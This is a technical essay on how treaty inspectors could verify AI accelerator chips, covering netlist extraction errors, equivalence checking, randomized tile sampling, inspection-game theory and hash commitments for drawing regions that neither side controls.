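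If only a tenth of an H100's 80 billion transistors formed ordinary four-transistor logic gates, the chip would have 2 billion gates, about 100,000 times as many as the largest circuit in the study. At the study's cost per gate, the AI agents would cost about $2.4 million, which a treaty inspectorate could afford. The chip's repeated structure would lower the cost, since an analyst who understands one streaming multiprocessor only has to check that the other 143 match. The final proof is a bigger obstacle than cost, because proofs about circuits with memory get harder as the design grows.

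One of the experiments resembles a search for a secret command. Efe and colleagues added a lock to three small circuits so that they worked properly only after receiving a particular sequence of inputs. A low-cost model found the sequence from the netlist in 52 of 60 attempts. The largest circuit had 882 gates before the lock was added, and the model was searching for a sequence known to exist. An inspector might have a larger circuit and not know whether it contains a trigger, but the result suggests that a secret trigger is hard to hide from someone who has the correct netlist.

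The method also depends on knowing what each gate does. When the researchers gave the cell types in a 43-gate circuit false labels, their simulation tests left 379 possible ways to match the labels to functions.

A plausible interpretation of a circuit can still be wrong. Another system, *RTLREX* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), used a language model with specialised tools to recover code for all 30 circuits from a 2022 design contest. One circuit added two inputs correctly up to a sum of 511, but gave −512 when the sum should have been 512, because it stored the result in too few bits. A reader who tested only small numbers would have called it an ordinary adder. The contest circuits are simpler than a processor because they have no memory of earlier inputs.

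### What 10,000 wrong connections do

All this analysis assumes a correct netlist, and Karadağ and colleagues criticise the field for that assumption. If a circuit has N connections and the laboratory misreads each with probability p, independently of the others, then

expected errors = p × N

chance of a perfect netlist ≈ e^(−p × N)

A large AI chip has tens of billions of transistors, so 10 billion vias is a cautious estimate:

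| Error rate per via | Expected errors among 10 billion vias | Chance of a perfect netlist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 500 million | None |
| 1 in a million | 10,000 | Practically none |
| 1 in a billion | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.1 | 90% |

The first row is close to the preliminary error rate of the scripts that traced wires on the Mifare card.

An inspector who only wants to count compute units can ignore 10,000 wrong vias. If these were spread evenly over the 144 streaming multiprocessors of a GH100, each would have about 70 wrong vias out of 70 million, and all 144 would still be easy to recognise.

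The search for a bypass is more sensitive to extraction errors. It may report a route that doesn't exist if the software has joined two wires by mistake, or overlook a real route if the software has missed a via. Random errors seldom hide a particular bypass. If the bypass runs through 20 vias and the error rate is one in a million per via, the chance that an error breaks it is about 1 in 50,000. False joins cause more trouble, because a few thousand of them could produce many apparent bypasses that someone has to check under the microscope.

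After that work the inspector would have strong evidence, but not proof. The operator could also cause errors deliberately. Thin, rough or closely spaced wires are the hardest to read, so a bypass made of them would be misread much more often than average.

Claims about what the chip does under every input are the most vulnerable to errors in the netlist. A formal tool proves properties of the netlist it receives, and a netlist with 10,000 wrong connections describes a different chip that probably wouldn't start up.

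Software can list every place where an input has nothing driving it, two outputs are joined together or a wire leads nowhere. Each of these is probably an imaging error. The software can't detect an error that turns one sensible circuit into another.

Extracting a second copy helps more. If each copy has 10,000 independent errors, the two netlists will disagree in about 20,000 places, which a person could check in two months at one minute each. The expected number of vias that are wrong in both netlists would be 10¹⁰ × 10⁻¹², or 0.01. Real errors are not fully independent, because the same software will misread the same difficult shape on both chips. If even 1% of the errors recur, comparing the netlists will miss 100 of them.

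Inspectors could also check the recovered netlist against a working chip. Almost every modern digital chip has scan chains, test circuits that let the factory set all the flip-flops, run the chip for one clock cycle and read the flip-flops again. Azriel and colleagues describe them as a way to learn a circuit without opening the chip. Inspectors could run the same test on the chip and on a simulation of the netlist, and investigate any differences. They would still depend on test circuits that the operator designed, and random tests would be very unlikely to set off a 64-bit trigger.

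### If the operator supplies the netlist

The inspection gets much easier if the operator hands over the netlist. The laboratory still has to image every layer, but it only investigates the places where its own netlist differs from the declared one. If its netlist has 10,000 errors, it has about 10,000 places to recheck, which is a month's work at a minute each. The laboratory would miss a deliberate change to a single via only if it misread that via in a way that matched the declared netlist. At an error rate of one in a million, the chance of this is at most one in a million. This estimate holds only if the software interprets the images without access to the declared netlist.

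Operators may also prefer to share a netlist rather than a layout, to keep the physical design private. Comparing netlists also avoids flagging harmless differences in shape, such as the metal fill that a factory adds.

If the two netlists have the same gates in the same arrangement, software can match them gate by gate. If the operator supplies something more abstract, such as source code, the inspector needs an equivalence-checking tool, which pairs each flip-flop on the chip with a register in the code. For each pair, the tool looks for an input that would give the two different next values. If no pair has such an input, the two designs behave identically. The pairing splits one very large problem into many small ones. Azriel and colleagues credit such matching points for the success of commercial tools on large designs, and consider reverse engineering without them many orders of magnitude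 harder.

An extracted netlist has no register names, so pairing its flip-flops with registers in the source code is difficult in itself. Mannos, Michnovicz and colleagues tested whether tools could do this from structure and behaviour on four designs in *Assured Trust Through RTL to GDS Formal Equivalence*, a poster from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. One commercial tool verified all four, in one case with help from an intermediate netlist. A second tool verified one, and a third failed on all three it attempted. The largest design had 8,627 registers. Only one of the netlists came from a layout file, and the researchers made the other three by scrambling existing netlists. None came from microscope images, so the test didn't cover imaging errors.

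In *A Decomposition Workflow for Integrated Circuit Verification and Validation* (2020), Kimura, Scholl and colleagues delayered and imaged a commercial 130-nanometre microcontroller, converted the images into a layout file, and recovered netlists for its read-only memory and one communications interface. To test formal verification, they planted various kinds of error in the layout of a floating-point unit, a circuit for arithmetic on fractional numbers, and extracted a netlist from each altered version. The verification exposed the errors. Because the team planted them in the layout, this test is better evidence for the verification than for the microscopy. Finally, they translated the netlists into code and ran it through the designers' original simulations.

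In later work on a serial interface, Kimura and colleagues went from the fabricated chip to a netlist that was logically equivalent to the original and passed all the designers' simulation checks. They caution that formal methods work on medium-sized designs but scale badly, and that simulations cover less of a design as it grows.

AI chips pose a particular problem here because they consist largely of multipliers. Azriel and colleagues report that standard solvers tend to fail when comparing two different multiplier designs. An inspector should therefore ask for the final netlist as well as the source code. The multipliers on the chip should then match the declared ones gate by gate, and the operator would have to explain how the netlist follows from the code.

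The rules also have to cover equivalence checks that do not finish. Tang and colleagues distinguish three results: equivalent, not equivalent and unknown. They criticise an earlier tool, WolFEx, for reporting success when it ran out of time without finding a difference. If a treaty allowed this, an operator could pass inspection by making its circuits hard to check.

An equivalence check also can't detect a hidden function that the operator included in the supplied netlist. Hallman, Landoll and colleagues write in *An Automated Pre-silicon IP Trustworthiness Assessment for Hardware Assurance* that a complete, trusted and independent model of a design can be used to prove that the design has no such function, but that these models generally don't exist except for certain critical components. Treaty parties could write a model together for a small security module. For the rest of the chip,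 their experts would have to read the operator's code.

### What a perfect netlist leaves open

Even without a single error, a netlist describes one circuit on one die:

| Open question | Why the netlist doesn't settle it | What the inspector needs as well |
|---|---|---|
| Which units are switched on? | It includes the fuse circuits but not necessarily their settings | Fuse readings and tests on a working chip |
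| What firmware does the chip run? | It includes the processors and memory cells but not rewritable contents | The program code, and a check that the chip accepts no other |
| How fast does the chip run? | It lists connections, not delays, voltage or cooling | Measurements on a working chip |
| Has the factory changed the doping? | An altered transistor can look normal, so the netlist shows the gate it appears to be | Electrical tests and special imaging of a sample |
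| What do the other dies in the package do? | Each die has its own circuit | A separate examination of every die |
| How many such chips exist? | One die says nothing about the quantity | Production records and inventories |

Doping is the only item that can make the netlist wrong. A factory can change the doping to leave a transistor permanently on or off, so that a gate gives the same output whatever its inputs. The netlist would still show a working gate, so every later proof would be about a circuit that differs from the one on the chip.

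Checking the other dies in the package could add a lot of work. Each stack of high-bandwidth memory normally has a logic die at its base, so a package with one compute die and six stacks contains at least seven circuits that could hold an undeclared function. The compute die is the obvious place to start, but finding no undeclared function there doesn't rule one out in the other dies.

Inspectors also have to read the firmware and fuse settings before extraction destroys the chip.

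### Should a treaty require full extraction?

Partial imaging cannot establish that a small bypass or trigger is absent, which is the best reason to require full extraction. Full extraction also takes less work than it first appears, because inspectors would extract only one die per design, and a 91-beam microscope could image its ten fine layers in about ten days. The analysis is getting easier too, if the results with AI agents carry over to larger circuits. Requiring full extraction could also deter designers from adding hidden functions, because they would have to expect that someone will eventually examine every gate.

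Nobody has published a complete extraction of a chip like those in today's AI data centres. If a treaty required full extraction, inspectors might fail to complete it, and the parties would then argue over whether an unfinished inspection counts as a violation. Extraction errors could also cause false accusations, and an operator who supplied no netlist could claim, perhaps correctly, that any suspicious connection was an imaging mistake.

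Secrecy is probably the hardest objection. Full extraction gives foreign experts the whole design, including any weaknesses in chips already in use. Efe and colleagues present their method as an attack, because readable code helps an adversary copy or alter a circuit. In their tests, a model made small changes correctly in 10 of 10 attempts from the recovered code and 7 of 10 from the raw netlist. A state might refuse to sign a treaty that exposed the designs of its best chips. An operator could also move the forbidden function into firmware, which extraction doesn't cover.

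These objections count more against routine extraction than against a right to demand it. A treaty could require operators to deposit a sealed copy of each design's final netlist and source code before production starts. Inspectors could then open the deposits for a few designs, chosen at random or because of earlier findings, and extract the full circuit from one die of each. Comparing that circuit with the deposited netlist would be easier than analyzing it without one, and the operator couldn't rewrite the netlist afterwards to fit what the inspectors found. The parties would still need to agree in advance how many unexplained mismatches to tolerate and what happens if the equivalence check returns "unknown".

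## Choosing regions that the operator cannot predict

Most inspections will image only part of each die. An operator who knows which part can hide a change elsewhere. If inspectors always imaged the security module and the memory interfaces, for example, the operator would only have to leave those regions unaltered. Choosing regions at random prevents this, because the operator may know how many regions inspectors will image, and even the odds for each one, but not which ones inspectors will choose.

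The evidence on random inspection comes mainly from arms-control theory, where mathematicians have studied it since the early 1960s, and partly from research on tampered chips. No inspectorate has used these methods on AI chips, so the figures for dies are calculations rather than test results.

Inspectors should check the blocks that the treaty requires, such as an off-switch, on every design, and use the draw only for the rest of the die. It does no harm if the operator expects the required blocks to be checked, because the aim is to make sure that they are as declared. Both checks count towards the area that a laboratory can image. If it can image 20 square millimetres of a die and the required block takes up 4, 16 are left for the draw.

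### The chance of hitting a change

Suppose inspectors divide an 800-square-millimetre die into 800 tiles of 1 square millimetre and image 20 of them. With 5-nanometre pixels, a single beam needs 67 minutes for one layer of a tile and 22 hours for 20 tiles, compared with 37 days for the whole layer. If all tiles have equal odds and the operator has altered M of them, then

chance of imaging an altered tile = 1 − C(800 − M, 20) ÷ C(800, 20)

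where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a.

| Altered tiles | Chance of a hit on one die | Dies for a 95% chance, separate draws | Dies for a 95% chance, no tile drawn twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 119 | 38 |
| 8 | 18% | 15 | 13 |
| 40 | 65% | 3 | 3 |
| 80 | 88% | 2 | 2 |

An operator adding dozens of undeclared compute units would have to alter dozens of tiles, and inspectors would probably find an altered tile on the first die. But a bypass wire can fit inside a single tile, and inspectors would miss it on 39 out of 40 dies.

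These figures assume that inspectors recognise every altered tile they image. On the 28-nanometre chip, Puschner and colleagues at first found only three of six replaced cells. If inspectors recognised a one-tile change half the time, separate draws would need 239 dies instead of 119 for a 95% chance of success. Without repetition, inspectors would have imaged every tile once after 40 dies, but with only a 50% chance of success. They would have to start again, reaching 95% after 176 dies. This assumes that each new image gives another chance to recognise the change, which is true if dust hid the cell the first time, but not if the replacement cell looks the same as the original.

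### Pooling dies from the same masks

The last two columns of the table rely on the fact that a factory prints every die of a design through the same set of masks, so a change to the masks appears in the same tile on every die. Inspectors can therefore image 20 tiles on one die, 20 different tiles on the next, and combine the results. After 38 dies, they have covered 760 of the 800 tiles, or 95%. If they instead make a separate draw for each die, some tiles repeat, so they need 119 dies to reach the same 95%.

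Pooling lets several laboratories share the work, each with its own die, and each laboratory only has to keep the surface flat over its own tiles. Inspectors can also stop after a few dies if a lower chance is good enough. Pooling doesn't reduce the total amount of imaging, though, because the 760 tiles add up to 95% of a die, and inspectors could image one complete die instead.

Random sampling also doesn't protect the design if the parties need a high chance of catching a change confined to one tile. That chance equals the share of the layout that inspectors have seen at least once, so for a 95% chance the operator has to reveal 95% of the layout, however the inspectors choose the tiles. Random sampling reduces both the inspectors' work and how much of the design is revealed only when a violation would have to spread over many tiles, or when a lower chance of detection is enough to deter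 the operator.

Pooling fails if the dies don't share a layout. A factory may use more than one set of masks for the same product, and the operator could alter just one set. If a tenth of the dies came from the altered masks, imaging 38 dies without repeating a tile would catch a one-tile change only 9.5% of the time, and choosing tiles separately for each die would take about 1,200 dies to reach 95%. Smaller dies can also differ within one mask, because one exposure covers up to about 26 by 33 millimetres. A mask can therefore hold two dies of 400 square millimetres side by side, and the operator could alter only one of them.

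An operator could also edit individual dies after manufacture. Engineers already use focused ion beams to cut and reconnect wires on prototypes. Editing thousands of chips this way would be too slow, but an operator might need to edit only a few. Inspectors would then have to select both an edited die and the tile that contains the edit. Infrared photographs are too coarse to show a moved wire. To find out how many mask sets exist, inspectors would do better to examine the factory's records of mask orders.

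Drawing without repetition has another weakness if inspectors work through the dies as the factory makes them. After 30 dies, the operator knows that inspectors have cleared 600 tiles and won't return to them, so it could order new masks that change one of those tiles. Inspectors can prevent this by collecting all 38 dies before they draw the first tile. For dies made later, they should start a new draw from all 800 tiles.

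### The inspection game

The RAND mathematician Dresher (1962) pointed out in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* that someone may tamper with the population from which inspectors draw their sample, to make a violation harder to detect. He treated inspection as a game between two opponents, in which the inspector can examine a fixed number of items, such as products from an assembly line. Ordinary statistics, by contrast, assumes that nobody arranges the defects to avoid detection.

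In the basic version, as Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, describe it, an inspector spreads a limited number of inspections over a series of stages, and a smuggler who sees each inspection as it happens decides when to act. They also discuss a simpler game in which both sides choose in advance. The inspector picks k out of n places and the opponent picks l. The best plan for both is to give every place equal odds, and the expected number of catches is

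k × l ÷ n

For 20 imaged tiles and 80 altered ones on a die of 800, this comes to two altered tiles per die.

Equal odds are right only if every tile is equally useful to the operator. On a real die, a bypass is more useful where the external links meet the control logic than in the middle of a multiplier array. Suppose that an undetected violation in a region would gain the operator V, that getting caught would cost it F, and that inspectors image the region with probability c. The operator's expected result is

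(1 − c) × V − c × F

The operator will choose the region where this is highest. The inspector's best reply is to move effort towards that region until no region is better than the others. If U is the result that the operator can then expect anywhere, each region needs

c = (V − U) ÷ (V + F)

and U follows from the condition that all the probabilities add up to the number of regions inspectors can image.

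Saad, Sanjab and colleagues (2017), in *Hardware Trojan Detection Game*, worked through a case with the same arithmetic. A chip maker can insert one of four types of hidden change, worth 1, 2, 4 and 12, and the buyer can test for two of the four. They chose the numbers for illustration, because nobody had real data. If the four types become four regions of a die, the formula gives these odds:

| Gain from an undetected violation | Odds of imaging, no penalty | Odds of imaging, penalty of 3.1 | Odds of imaging, penalty of 8 |
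|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 25% | 35% |
| 2 | 40% | 39% | 42% |
| 4 | 70% | 56% | 52% |
| 12 | 90% | 80% | 71% |
| Operator's expected result | +1.2 | about 0 | −2.2 |

Without a penalty, inspectors should ignore the least valuable region, because the operator would gain only 1 from a violation there and can expect 1.2 from one in any other region. *GUARD* (2025), which builds test cases for games of this kind, similarly gives no protection to targets below a certain value. As the penalty rises, even a small violation becomes a risk for the operator, and inspectors can spread their effort more evenly. Saad and colleagues found that the two sides break even at a penalty of about 3. Above that, an operator who is free to comply should do so.

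The same formula shows how much imaging is enough to deter. A violation stops paying once

c = V ÷ (V + F)

Imaging twenty tiles from one die gives each tile a 2.5% chance of being imaged, which deters an operator only if its loss from being caught is at least 39 times its gain from cheating. Imaging twenty different tiles on each of ten dies raises the chance to 25%, and a loss of three times the gain is then enough. A treaty with severe penalties may therefore not need a 95% chance of detection. But the gain (V) and the loss (F) are political judgements. A state that expects a decisive military advantage from a hidden function, and only mild sanctions if inspectors find it, might cheat even if the chance of detection is 90%.

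Weighting the random draw toward tiles where a violation would gain the operator more also helps. Suppose that 100 of the 800 tiles contain control logic, where a violation would gain the operator five times as much as elsewhere. Inspectors with 20 tiles per die should then take 8 from those 100 and 12 from the other 700. The penalty needed to deter violations is then about 11.5 times the larger gain, instead of 39 times with equal odds. Avenhaus and Kilgour (2003), in *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, pose this problem for an inspectorate that has to divide its resources among several states and wants to know the smallest budget that would deter all of them.

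Inspectors can easily overdo the weighting. Saad and colleagues also simulated players who misjudge probabilities as psychologists have observed people doing when they face risky choices. In one simulation, a badly biased defender spent all its effort on combinations that included the most damaging type. The attacker switched to the two least damaging types, and the defender's expected result fell by about 76%. An operator would have reason to respond the same way to an inspector who images the control logic on every die and never looks at the compute units.

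Inspectors should also be careful about learning from past results. *The Seeker's Dilemma* (2024) describes an earlier model in which the defender studies the attacker's habits in a first round and uses what it learned in a second. This gives the attacker a reason to "play dumb" in the first round. An operator could let inspectors find a minor discrepancy in one corner of the die so that they concentrate there in future. Inspectors would be safer basing the weights on what the operator would gain from a violation, and keeping part of the draw at equal odds in case the weights are wrong. If they drew 10 of their 20 tiles at equal odds, every tile would have at least a 1.25% chance of being chosen on each die.

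The inspector also needs a way to draw regions with the chances that the formula gives. For the example with a penalty of 8, an inspector could lay the four regions end to end along a ruler, with lengths of 0.35, 0.42, 0.52 and 0.71, for a total of 2. A random number between 0 and 1 marks the first point, and the second point lies 1 further along. The inspector images the regions in which the two points fall. A random number of 0.5 selects the second and fourth regions. Shuffling the regions before each draw allows more combinations. McCann and Dahan (2025) take the same two steps in a much larger game, where detection is imperfect and neither side knows the other's resources. They first work out the chance of detection at each location and then find combinations of inspections that produce it.

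### Announcing the odds

Inspectors can make the odds public. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) analyses games in which the attacker knows the defender's odds before choosing a target, but not the outcome of the draw. Publishing the odds can even help. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) compares an inspector who uses the best odds without committing to them with one who commits to them verifiably, for example with a roulette wheel. Without the commitment, the inspected party still violates some of the time, but a verifiable commitment makes compliance the inspected party's best reply as long as the inspector has inspections left.

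Once the operator knows that the inspections have run out, it violates at every remaining opportunity. An inspectorate with money for four visits a year therefore shouldn't let the operator find out that the September visit was the fourth. One solution is to set no fixed total and use a separate random draw for each production batch to decide whether to inspect it. The cost then varies from year to year, but the operator never reaches a period when it knows it won't be inspected.

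### A draw that neither side controls

If unpredictability were all that mattered, the inspector could draw the tiles alone. The operator would then have no proof that the draw was random, and might suspect the inspector of picking its most valuable circuits in order to copy them. Both sides therefore have to take part. The draw is one step in a longer procedure:

| Step | What it prevents |
|---|---|
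| The operator commits to the layout by hashing every tile | Redrawing a tile to match the chip after the draw |
| Both sides seal the sample dies in joint custody | Swapping an altered die for a clean one, or planting an altered one |
| Both sides contribute to the random draw | Steering the draw towards clean regions or towards secret ones |
| The operator opens only the drawn tiles | Inspectors collecting the rest of the layout |
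| The inspectors image those tiles and compare | Passing a chip that departs from its layout |

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value, often 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same value, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from the value to the file, or to find two files with the same value. If an operator publishes the hash of a drawing, the drawing can stay secret, but the operator can't change it later without someone noticing. Without this commitment, the comparison would be worthless, because the operator could wait for the draw and then supply drawings that show the tiles as the factory made them.

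In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2019), Philippe, Glaser and Felten designed a commitment that a state can open one piece at a time. Their example was North Korea, which might agree to declare its nuclear sites but not to give the United States a list of targets. They laid a grid of 151,200 points over the map and gave each point an entry, including the points with nothing there. A computer hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root, remains. North Korean diplomats could bring the root to the first meeting on a piece of paper. Later, they could reveal one site and prove that it had been in the declaration from the start, without revealing anything about the others.

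The die's natural grid of 800 tiles fits into a structure with 1,024 entries and ten levels of pairing. To open a tile, the operator supplies its drawing and ten hashes, and the inspector recomputes the root from them. Each entry also needs a long random number, which the operator keeps secret until it opens the tile. Without these numbers, two tiles with identical compute units would have identical hashes, and inspectors could test guesses about the content of tiles they hadn't selected.

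Each entry on the grid belongs to one fixed place, which also prevents the operator from using a clean tile twice, as it could on a plain list. *Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025) describes a state that promises to keep at least 200 of its 300 missile silos empty. The state publishes a hashed list of 200 empty silos, and every six months it opens one at random to satellite cameras. If it secretly kept 150 missiles, it would have only 150 empty silos, but it could fill the list by entering 50 of them twice. Patton and Podvig propose revealing two entries at each draw to guard against duplicates, but note that the chance of finding one is small. In this case it would be about 1 in 400 per draw.

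The commitment doesn't show that the layout is harmless, so someone still has to check the full file for a bypass. Auditors could search it on a computer that never leaves the operator's premises and have that computer calculate the root. If this root matches the one the inspectors hold, the auditors have searched the same layout that the inspectors are sampling. The operator could instead provide a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that data obey a rule without revealing the data. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) uses such proofs for warhead records. A layout with billions of transistors is far larger than those records, and the rule "contains no bypass" would be hard to state precisely.

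The timing of the draw depends on how quickly the operator could remove the evidence. Removing a missile from a silo takes hours, so Patton and Podvig consider it safe to announce the choice a day ahead. But someone could swap a die in seconds, so before the draw both sides have to choose the dies at random from the production batch, record their serial numbers and seal them in a container that neither can open alone.

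Drawing the tiles is a version of a problem that the computer scientist Manuel Blum posed in 1981, which is how two people who don't trust each other can toss a coin over the telephone. One solution again uses hashes. The operator and the inspector each choose a long random number and exchange the hashes of their numbers. They reveal the numbers only after this exchange, and a computer combines the two. Neither side can adapt its number to the other's, so the result is random even if only one of them chose honestly.

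The side that reveals its number second can calculate the result before the other side does. If the operator went second and saw that the draw included its altered tile, it could claim that its computer had failed and ask for a new draw. The rules could treat a refusal to reveal the number as a violation, but this would also punish an operator whose computer really had failed. It is better if neither side can know the result when it reveals its number.

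A public source of random numbers makes it possible to choose regions that the operator cannot predict. Patton and Podvig list several such sources. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the University of Chile and a Brazilian laboratory run "randomness beacons", which publish a new 512-bit number every 30 or 60 seconds. The Chilean beacon uses earthquake signals and data from Santiago's buses and trains. In a service called drand, many independent participants generate the random numbers together, and lotteries such as EuroMillions hold public draws under close scrutiny. The operator and the inspector would first reveal their own numbers, then combine them with the number the beacon publishes at a time they had agreed in advance.

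A treaty between the United States and China could hardly rely on the American beacon alone, because whoever ran it could wait for both sides to reveal their numbers and then publish a value that produced a convenient selection of regions. The parties could instead choose a neutral beacon or combine several.

The remaining steps are routine, but the parties have to agree on them before the draw. Otherwise, either side could argue afterwards for the version that suited it. In Patton and Podvig's example, a computer takes 32 bits of the beacon's number, divides by 200 and uses the remainder to pick a tile. Drawing 20 tiles this way takes 640 bits, more than the beacon's 512-bit number contains, so the computer has to stretch the number by hashing it repeatedly with a counter. It also has to skip any tile already drawn.

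When the operator reveals the drawings of the selected tiles, they should go to the people who make the comparison, not to the microscope team. An analyst who knows what a blurred via ought to look like may see it that way. The microscope team should also hand over hashes of its images before anyone compares them with the drawings, so that nobody can later edit an image to create or remove a mismatch.

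### Disputes after the sample is gone

If the inspectors report an undeclared wire in one tile, the operator may say it was a scratch or a forgery, and by then the laboratory may have polished the layer away. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, notes from a workshop on checking secure chips, raises this problem but doesn't solve it. The participants wondered whether an analyst could stop halfway and use the rest of the chip as evidence. But a chip usually proves its identity with a secret key, and a half-destroyed chip can no longer do that. They suggested putting a watermark in the hardware, or working in public, as officials do when they recount votes.

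Pooling is a better solution for changes made through the masks. If the wire in tile 412 is real, every die made from those masks has it. The parties can keep spare dies in joint custody and, when a dispute arises, let a second laboratory open tile 412 on one of them while both sides watch. A scratch won't be in the same place on both dies. If only a tenth of the dies had the change, the second laboratory would need 29 spares for a 95% chance of finding another example. Pooling can't confirm a change that someone made to a single die, because no other die would have it.

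In that case the original die is the only evidence, so the laboratory should stop polishing as soon as it sees a mismatch, leave the layer exposed and seal the die until the operator's experts have examined it. This works only if somebody compares the images before the next layer is removed. With a single beam and 20 tiles, polishing would pause for this about once a day. The die is then identified by the seals and an unbroken record of who had it, rather than by the chip's own key.

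### Checking the analysts

Inspectors can also fail by being careless. An analyst who reports "no mismatch" for every tile will almost always be right, because most tiles are clean. The workshop notes propose mixing deliberately altered chips into the sample. The manufacturer registers the altered chips with a hashed list identifying them, and reveals the list after the analysts have reported.

The participants considered it a drawback that the manufacturer has to cooperate in making tampered chips, since this could create new opportunities for an attack. A treaty inspectorate could instead alter the drawings of the opened tiles, as Puschner and colleagues did with their design files. After checking a drawing against the root, a small group would replace a cell or move a wire in some copies and pass these to the people who make the comparison. An analyst who had skipped the imaging and faked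 a picture from the drawing would reproduce the false detail, which would reveal the fraud.

A few planted changes are enough to expose an analyst who skips much of the work. One who looks at only half the tiles has about a 3% chance of reporting all of five planted changes. Measuring a laboratory's skill takes more planted changes. To be 95% confident that the laboratory finds at least 95% of changes, the inspectorate would have to plant 59, and the laboratory would have to find them all. The planted changes should also resemble the ones that an operator would make, because finding missing memory arrays doesn't show that a laboratory can find a swapped logic gate.

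The workshop did not settle what to do when an analyst misses a chip on the list of altered ones or reports a chip that isn't on it. Altered drawings make both cases easier to settle. If the analyst misses a listed chip, a second analyst can check whether the saved images show the difference. If the analyst reports an unlisted chip, the laboratory has found either an error or a real violation, and a spare die can show which.

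Planted changes don't stop an analyst who works for the operator. The operator knows where the real change is and can tell the analyst to ignore that tile and report everything else, so the analyst would pass every test. To guard against this, the inspectorate has to send the same tile from two dies to laboratories in two countries, without telling either that the other has it. Doing this for every tile doubles the imaging. The inspectorate could do it for a random tenth of the tiles instead, but then a bribed analyst would have a 90% chance of going undetected.

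### Secret regions and unspoken suspicions

An operator may ask inspectors to leave out its most secret circuits. If the parties agree to exclude 40 tiles, those tiles become the obvious place to hide a change, and inspecting more dies will not help find it. Dresher warned about this effect, which arises here because the operator has decided what the inspectors can sample.

A right to refuse tiles after the draw can weaken an inspection more, though it may sound more modest. Suppose the operator may withhold one of the 20 drawn tiles on each die without giving a reason. The operator can then hide any change confined to a single tile by refusing that tile whenever it is drawn. To see a change spread over 80 tiles, inspectors must draw at least two of the altered tiles, which lowers their chance of seeing it on one die from 88% to 61%.

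If the parties can't avoid exclusions, they should fix the area before the operator commits to the layout and check it in other ways. Besides taking a coarse image, inspectors could look for undeclared wires in a narrow strip around the area, as they might around an accelerator's logic. A single beam could image ten fine layers of a 10-micrometre-wide strip around a square of 40 square millimetres in less than three hours. This check could still miss a hidden circuit that uses only the declared wires. Alternatively, a sealed machine could make the comparison and display only "match" or "no match". Researchers have built such "information barriers" for measuring nuclear warheads. However, both sides would have to trust the machine, which would probably contain chips of its own.

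Inspectors may also have secrets to protect, such as a tip from a spy or defector that tile 412 contains a bypass. Asking for that tile would reveal what they know and perhaps who told them. A random draw has a 2.5% chance of including the tile on any one die, and inspectors can't secretly raise those odds because the operator has to be able to verify the draw.

The parties could allow inspectors a few free choices on every die, say 2 tiles out of 20. Inspectors should use both each time, whether they suspect anything or not, so that their choices reveal little about their suspicions. This reduces random coverage somewhat, and the operator may fear that inspectors will spend the free choices on its best circuits. Philippe and colleagues propose something similar for undeclared sites. A state that suspects a location names its coordinates, and the other side has to prove whether that point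 is in its declaration. Asking reveals the suspicion, though the state could hide it by also asking about several places that don't interest it.

Inspectors can also act on suspicions raised by people outside the inspectorate. According to Baker, national intelligence agencies voluntarily pass tips to international nuclear inspectors. The workshop notes suggest letting whistleblowers nominate chips for analysis if they put down a deposit. This would discourage frivolous claims, but it would also discourage whistleblowers who can't afford the deposit.

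States are often reluctant to act on a suspicion even when a treaty lets them. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, report that states have tended not to request special inspections when the suspected violator had a powerful ally. They recommend automatic triggers, so that nobody has to make an accusation. For chips, the parties could agree that an unexplained area in the coarse image, or a mismatch in any tile, adds the eight surrounding tiles to the sample. An operator would have little reason to take offence, because it would have accepted the rule before anyone knew which tiles would be affected.
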